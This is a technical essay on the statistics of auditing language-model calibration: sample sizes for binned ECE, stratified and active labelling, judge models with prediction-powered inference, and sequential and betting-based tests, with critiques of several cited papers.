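Asking different questions changes the distribution of a model's confidences. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Every question has four options, so a model that is purely guessing should report 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidences, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite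 reported either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly all its answers.

Accuracy ranged from 55% to 83%, and five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than random guessing with 25% confidence. Differences this large are informative even with 200 questions. The lowest binned ECEs, 6.7% for GPT-5 Standard and 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, are uninformative because, with ten bins and 200 answers, a calibrated model with the same Brier score could have an expected binned ECE of up to about six percentage points.

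Each model answered the 200 questions three times, for 600 answers. The published variation between runs implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between answers to the same question, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. The published standard deviations also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.5% in all three runs, so its standard deviation is zero, but a new set of 200 questions would typically change its accuracy by about three percentage points.

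Choosing unusual questions to spread out the confidences can bias the audit. The answers a model marks 99% on trick questions may be less accurate than those it marks 99% in ordinary use, and a larger sample of trick questions won't correct the difference. An auditor who adds such questions to fill in the middle of the calibration curve should analyse them separately.

### An audit with 47 questions

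Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. They wrote 47 trick questions and ran each three times with different random seeds, using Llama-3.1-8B with four amounts of reasoning and Llama-3.3-70B with none. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and they acknowledge that uncertain answers may have been more likely to be unusable. They put the effective sample at 40 to 50 answers per condition and call this the minimum for a stable ECE, although they treat their estimates as only indicative.

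That minimum is too low for the reported ECEs, which run from 1.5% to 10.4%. With 45 answers near 95% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected binned ECE of 2.6 percentage points if all the answers fall in one bin, and about eight points if they are spread equally over ten. Reducing this expected error to one point would take about 300 answers in one bin or 3,000 spread equally over ten. Running the same 47 questions with more seeds would help little if the model repeats its mistakes.

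Forty-five answers can still reveal gross overconfidence. In the earlier example with confidences of 99% and 90%, 45 answers were enough to detect an average gap of ten points with 80% power. The gaps in this audit are much larger. Without reasoning, for example, the small model's average confidence was 49 points above its accuracy.

Binned ECE can never be smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because taking absolute values in each bin stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling. Hiremath and Hiremath report ECEs below this gap in all five conditions, including an ECE of 4.4% where the gap is 49 points. So these ECEs must be wrong, whatever the sample size.

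Correcting them reverses the main result. The paper concludes that the small model's calibration is worst after brief reasoning. In that condition, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 73.2%, so the true binned ECE is between 25% and 29%. Without reasoning, the ECE is at least 49%.

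## How can the number of labelled answers be reduced?

Generating an answer usually costs much less than grading it, so an auditor who only wants to check the answers marked 99% can grade just those. If the model marks one answer in five 99%, it has to answer about 4,500 questions to produce the 905 such answers needed to detect a true accuracy of 98%, but the auditor only has to grade those 905.

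### Weighting the groups back together

Answers selected in this way no longer resemble the model's ordinary output, so their plain average is misleading. Suppose the model is right on 98% of the answers it marks 99% and on 80% of the rest, and the auditor grades 905 of the first kind and 300 of the second. The plain average is 93.5%. The correct figure weights each group's observed accuracy, âⱼ, by its share πⱼ of all the answers the model gave:

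$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat a_j$$

In this example, the estimated overall accuracy is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 80%, or 83.6%. The auditor can use the same weights to estimate the mean calibration gap and binned ECE. The auditor has to choose answers at random within each group, but the stated confidences don't have to be calibrated, because they are only used to sort the answers into groups.

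If the auditor grades nⱼ answers from group j, the variance of the overall figure is

$$\sum_j \pi_j^2\,\frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{n_j}$$

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance of the estimated overconfidence is smallest when the number given to each confidence group, nⱼ, is proportional to πⱼ√(aⱼ(1−aⱼ)), where πⱼ is the group's share of all answers and aⱼ is its accuracy. This rule is called Neyman allocation. If a model gives half its answers 99% confidence and half 90%, the rule assigns three quarters of the labels to the 90% answers. Detecting two points of average overconfidence then takes about 620 labels instead of 770. This modest saving comes from taking labels away from the 99% answers, where outcomes vary least, so the rule is the wrong design for an auditor who mainly wants to check those answers.

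Choi and colleagues tested several allocations of labels on 8,000 exam questions that GPT-5.5 had already answered, with a known accuracy of 80.54%. They sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence, each initially 20 points wide. They then simulated partial audits with five budgets, drawing 5,000 samples for every combination of budget and allocation. The table gives the results for a budget of 200 labels. The last column shows the calculated number of labels a simple random sample would need for the same precision.

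| Allocation of 200 labels | Typical error | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 4.56 points | 75 |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 | 250 |
| Neyman, using the true accuracies | 2.41 | 260 |

Equal allocation uses many labels on groups that contain few answers, so it does far worse than ignoring confidence. Proportional allocation saves about a fifth of the labels. These figures are for overall accuracy. The top group covered every confidence above 80%, so the experiment doesn't show how well such an audit would check answers given with 99% confidence.

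Neyman allocation depends on the accuracies that the audit is meant to measure, so Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage version. The auditor grades ten answers from each group, estimates how much outcomes vary there, and allocates the remaining labels accordingly. At high confidence, the first ten answers will usually all be right, which would suggest no variation and no need for further labels. To prevent this, the method adds half a right answer and half a wrong one to each group's counts. Ten right answers out of ten then give an estimated standard deviation of 0.21, about twice the true value for an accuracy of 99%, so the group gets more labels than it needs.

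### Choosing answers as the audit goes along

An auditor can also use each grade to decide which answer to grade next. Ji, Logan and colleagues group answers by stated confidence and choose between the groups with Thompson sampling. This method keeps a beta posterior for each group's accuracy. At every step, it draws one plausible accuracy from each posterior, calculates which group would be most useful to grade if those accuracies were correct, and picks a random answer from that group. The new grade then updates the group's posterior.

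Which labels are most useful depends on the goal. To find the worst-calibrated group, the method favours groups whose drawn accuracies are far from their stated confidences. To estimate every group's accuracy, with larger groups counting for more, the ideal number of labels for each group is proportional to √(πⱼaⱼ(1−aⱼ)). If a calibrated model marks a fifth of its answers 99% and the rest 90%, this formula assigns only 14% of the labels to the 99% answers, fewer than the 20% expected in a random sample. An auditor who wants the same relative precision for both error rates would instead put 92% of the labels on the 99% answers. Ji, Logan and colleagues report needing far fewer labels than random selection on image and text classifiers, but their objective measures errors in percentage points, so a doubling of the error rate at 99% counts for little.

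In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) choose individual answers instead of groups. A second model predicts how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the auditor is more likely to grade those with a higher predicted chance of error. The auditor weights each grade in inverse proportion to the answer's chance of selection, so an answer with five times the usual chance counts a fifth as much. With the right weights, the audit's estimate is unbiased even if the second model predicts poorly.

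Stratified sampling can help when errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of 3,000 answers, and 60 of them (2%) are wrong. A second model flags 48 of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, 195 in all. With 400 labels to assign, Neyman allocation puts about 126 on flagged answers and 274 on the others. The resulting estimate of the error rate is as precise as one from labelling more than 900 answers chosen at random.

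This method is weakest in the unflagged group, where the auditor should expect to find only about one error. Each error found there adds 0.34 percentage points to the estimated error rate, compared with 0.05 for an error in the flagged group. If the auditor finds none, the error rate in the unflagged group could still be as high as 1.1%, by the rule of three. Active choice can therefore halve the number of labels needed for a good estimate, but ruling out errors that the second model misses still requires a large sample of unflagged answers.

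### A faster rate for active audits?

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang claims a much larger benefit when the auditor can choose which confidences to check. The margin of error on the true calibration error would be proportional to √(e/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of labels. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels instead of eight, and the steepness of the reliability curve would no longer matter.

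The auditor in this theorem picks a confidence level and requests as many graded answers at that level as needed. This is realistic with verbal confidences, since the auditor can generate answers until enough of them have a stated confidence of 95%. With token probabilities, the auditor has to use answers whose confidences are close to the chosen level.

In the proof's first phase, the auditor spreads half the labels over many evenly spaced levels and sets aside the levels where the gap is clearly positive or clearly negative. In the second phase, the auditor uses the other half on these levels, where the sign is known and the absolute value no longer causes bias. The proof then assumes that the remaining levels cover only a narrow part of the scale, because the curve has to cross the diagonal quickly. But the smoothness condition sets only an upper limit on how steep the curve can be. The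 curve of a nearly calibrated model can therefore stay so close to the diagonal everywhere that the auditor never finds a level where the gap is clearly positive or negative.

With an error rate of 1%, a steepness of 1 and 10,000 labels, the claimed margin is 0.1 points. The recipe spreads 5,000 labels over 1,000 levels, five at each, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points per level. For a calibrated model, that phase would be almost uninformative. A calibrated model's curve also gives the auditor no reason to prefer one level to another, so actively choosing levels probably has little advantage over sampling them evenly.

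Wang's experiment doesn't test this case. With 2,000 labels from MMLU, the active method estimated the calibration error of three models to within 0.8 to 0.9 points. All three were overconfident by 12 to 26 points, so nearly all the gaps had the same sign. The ordinary mean gap over 2,000 randomly chosen answers would have had a standard error of 0.8 to 1.0 points.

### Why an audit can't do without labels

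Suppose a model names the holders of 1,000 public offices and gives 99% confidence for every answer. Before an election 990 of the answers are right, and after it 950 are. The model's text, token probabilities and internal activity are the same both times, but the model is calibrated before the election and overconfident by four points afterwards. Any method that looks only at the model must give the same estimate of calibration error both times, so at least one of the estimates is wrong by two points or more.

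Wang's proof that an audit needs labels uses pairs of worlds like these two days. If their calibration errors differ by d, an estimate made without labels is off by at least d/2 in one of them. Repeating questions, asking the model to check itself or using more computing power doesn't help. Access to the model's weights and training data doesn't help either, because calibration depends on how the answers compare with the facts.

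Wang extends the theorem to a second model acting as judge, however capable it is. This holds if the judge is given only the questions and answers and relies on what it learned in training. The theorem doesn't apply to a judge that looks up the current office holders, because its verdicts would differ between the two days.

Even a judge without such access may be accurate in practice. The auditor needs some labels to check this, but the theorem concerns only the worst case and doesn't set a minimum number for that check. The auditor also needs fewer labels if the form of the reliability curve is known. If one parameter describes the curve, as when a developer corrects all the confidences with a single adjustment, the margin of error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled answers, though someone still has to grade those answers to estimate the parameter.

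Wang's supporting experiment adds little evidence. Wang tested whether stated confidence is correlated with the size of the calibration gap across bins, and found no significant correlation for most combinations of model and question set. Several of the results are a correlation of −0.5 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three bins would give, and a test on so few points could hardly detect any relationship.

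### Correcting a judge model with human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a judge model without trusting it. The judge grades all N answers, and people grade a random subset of n. Let fᵢ be 1 if the judge accepts answer i and yᵢ be 1 if it is really right. The estimated accuracy is

$$\hat a = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i-\lambda f_i)$$

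With the weight λ set to 1, the first term is the share of answers the judge accepts, and the second corrects that share for the judge's average error. Suppose the judge accepts 93.5% of 3,000 answers to which the model gave 99% confidence. In a random sample of 300 of these, the judge accepts 280 and people accept 294. The correction is therefore 14/300, or 4.7 percentage points, which raises the estimated accuracy to 98.2%.

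The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(y-\lambda f)$$

Using a judge can make the variance of the estimate larger than it would be with the human labels alone. The second model in the earlier example rejects 80% of wrong answers but also 5% of right ones. When 2% of answers are wrong, most of its rejections are mistakes. With 300 human labels, giving this judge a weight of λ = 1 multiplies the variance by about 2.4, while the best weight is 0.24. A later version of the method, PPI++, estimates the weight from the data.

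With the best weight, the n labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a software package that applies these corrections. In simulations, the gain became worthwhile at a squared correlation of about 0.4, where the human labels counted for roughly 1.5 times their number. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use.

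These thresholds are hard to reach when errors are rare. The table assumes 300 human labels, 3,000 answers and a judge that catches 80% of errors.

| Error rate | Right answers rejected | Judge's verdicts that are right | Squared correlation | 300 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 92.0% | 0.56 | 610 |
| 2% | 5% | 94.7% | 0.18 | 360 |
| 2% | 2% | 97.6% | 0.35 | 440 |
| 1% | 2% | 97.8% | 0.22 | 375 |

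The first two rows use the same judge. Correcting the average with it doubles the value of the labels on a typical mixture of answers, but adds only a fifth on the answers marked 99%. Using the judge to decide which of those answers to grade more than doubled the value of the labels. For rare errors, then, a judge is more useful for finding answers to check than for correcting an average afterwards. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two uses. It applies the correction to actively chosen labels, and adapts the choice to the correction by looking for answers where the judge's error is likely to be large. Its tests covered tabular data and images, not language models.

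Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels and sets a hard minimum of 15. An audit of high-confidence answers needs many more. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 answers contains no errors 55% of the time, and such a sample can't show whether the judge misses errors. If the judge and the human labellers agree on all 30, the formula treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo warns about this and suggests adding two artificial disagreements, one in each direction. The labelled answers must be a random sample, and they must not be used to improve the judge's instructions, because the correction would then understate the judge's mistakes.

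Choi and colleagues got worse results with a different correction. They estimate the shares of right and wrong answers that a judge accepts, then use these to infer the model's accuracy from the judge's overall acceptance rate. Among 56 pairings of a model and a judge on text questions, only six needed fewer human labels than direct grading, and no pairing did on questions with images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels from direct grading. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it took four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

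Their method relies fully on the judge, whereas the tuned weight in prediction-powered inference can fall to zero. The comparison also omits the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on, which would be considerable at high confidence.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed sample of 905 answers is often larger than necessary. If the first 100 answers marked 99% contain eight errors, the model is already clearly overconfident at that level. A sequential test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, lets the auditor check after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm.

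To decide between true accuracies of 99% and 98%, the auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1. An error is twice as likely at 98% as at 99%, so each error doubles the score. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a drop of about 1%. The auditor reports overconfidence if the score reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16 and accepts 99% if it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. These limits give approximately the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power.

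| Errors so far | Accept 99% at answer | Report overconfidence if the latest error came by answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 154 | never |
| 2 | 293 | never |
| 4 | 431 | 4 |
| 6 | 570 | 142 |
| 8 | 708 | 281 |

Wald's formula gives an average length of 430 answers if the true accuracy is 99% and 487 if it is 98%, about half the fixed sample. The formula does not account for the final error usually carrying the score past the limit. With that included, the averages are roughly 440 and 530. The test takes longest when the true accuracy lies between the two values, averaging more than 600 answers at 98.6%. An individual audit can also run past 905 answers, so the auditor needs to plan for that.

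Acceptance means only that the data fit an accuracy of 99% better than one of 98%. With 154 answers and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still 1.9% by the rule of three. An auditor who must show that the error rate is below 1% needs a different test.

Stopping early also doesn't change how the required sample grows as the gap shrinks. Wang proves in an appendix that detecting a gap of d still takes, on average, at least on the order of e/d² answers. The same appendix claims that a sequential audit can estimate the true calibration error with on the order of e/d² answers, which contradicts the paper's own result that estimation takes about Le/d³. The argument for this claim treats binned ECE as a simple average and leaves out its bias.

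### Betting against calibration

Wald's score can also be read as the money of a gambler who bets that the model is overconfident. If the model is calibrated, the bets are fair. Each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, which doubles the money, and the small losses on right answers exactly balance that gain on average. Statisticians call such a running total an e-value if its expected value is at most 1 when the claim being tested is true. If the model is calibrated, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor looks and for whatever reason the audit ends.

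With this rule, the auditor needs no lower limit and no planned sample size. If the true accuracy is 98%, the score will eventually reach 20, after about 830 answers on average, which is fewer than the fixed sample of 905. If the model is calibrated, the auditor can stop when the budget runs out, or extend the budget and continue from the same score.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values for weather forecasts, which arrive every day with no natural end. The tests check whether observed values fall where the forecast distributions imply, so they would need to be adapted for answers that are marked right or wrong. In simulations, their power was competitive with that of tests that require a fixed evaluation period.

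*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) notes that an e-value doesn't identify the kind of miscalibration, though its changes over time can show which periods to examine more closely. The same would be true for a language model that a company checks every week. Forecasts made several days ahead need a higher threshold because their periods overlap. For a five-day lead time, the paper's formula raises the threshold from 20 to about 87.

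Dey and colleagues use betting for a practical decision, whether to replace a model's confidences with a corrected version. For each question they compute D, the corrected version's squared error minus the original's, averaged over the answers to that question. B is the largest difference that the correction could produce. The gambler stakes a fixed fraction s on the correction being better:

$$E = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \prod_{j=1}^{J}\left(1 - s\,\frac{D_j}{B}\right)$$

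J is the number of questions, and the average covers five stakes from 5% to 90%, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the best one. If the correction doesn't lower the expected squared error, the expected value of E is at most 1. The auditor adopts the correction if E reaches 20, or 20 times the number of candidates when there are several, which keeps the risk of adopting a useless one to at most 5%. Dey and colleagues state this for a fixed number of questions, but E has the same property as the gambler's money above, so the limit would still hold if the auditor checked E after every question.

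In 47,400 replays of stored results, the betting rule adopted a better candidate 42.95% of the time. A standard confidence-limit method, the one-sided empirical Bernstein bound, did so 15.09% of the time with the same labels. Neither figure measures how often recalibration alone helps, because most adopted candidates used information beyond the original confidence. In simulations with known improvements, the betting rule needed half as many labelled questions in three populations and a quarter as many in a fourth. Adding predictions from a perfect judge didn't reduce the number further.

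Even so, justifying a correction can take more labels than detecting the problem. If a model is right on 97% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, a fixed-size test needs about 300 of those answers to detect the overconfidence. Lowering the stated confidence to 97% reduces the squared error only if the true accuracy is below 98%. To justify that change, a betting test has to distinguish 97% from 98% rather than from 99%, which takes about 1,400 answers on average with the best stake.
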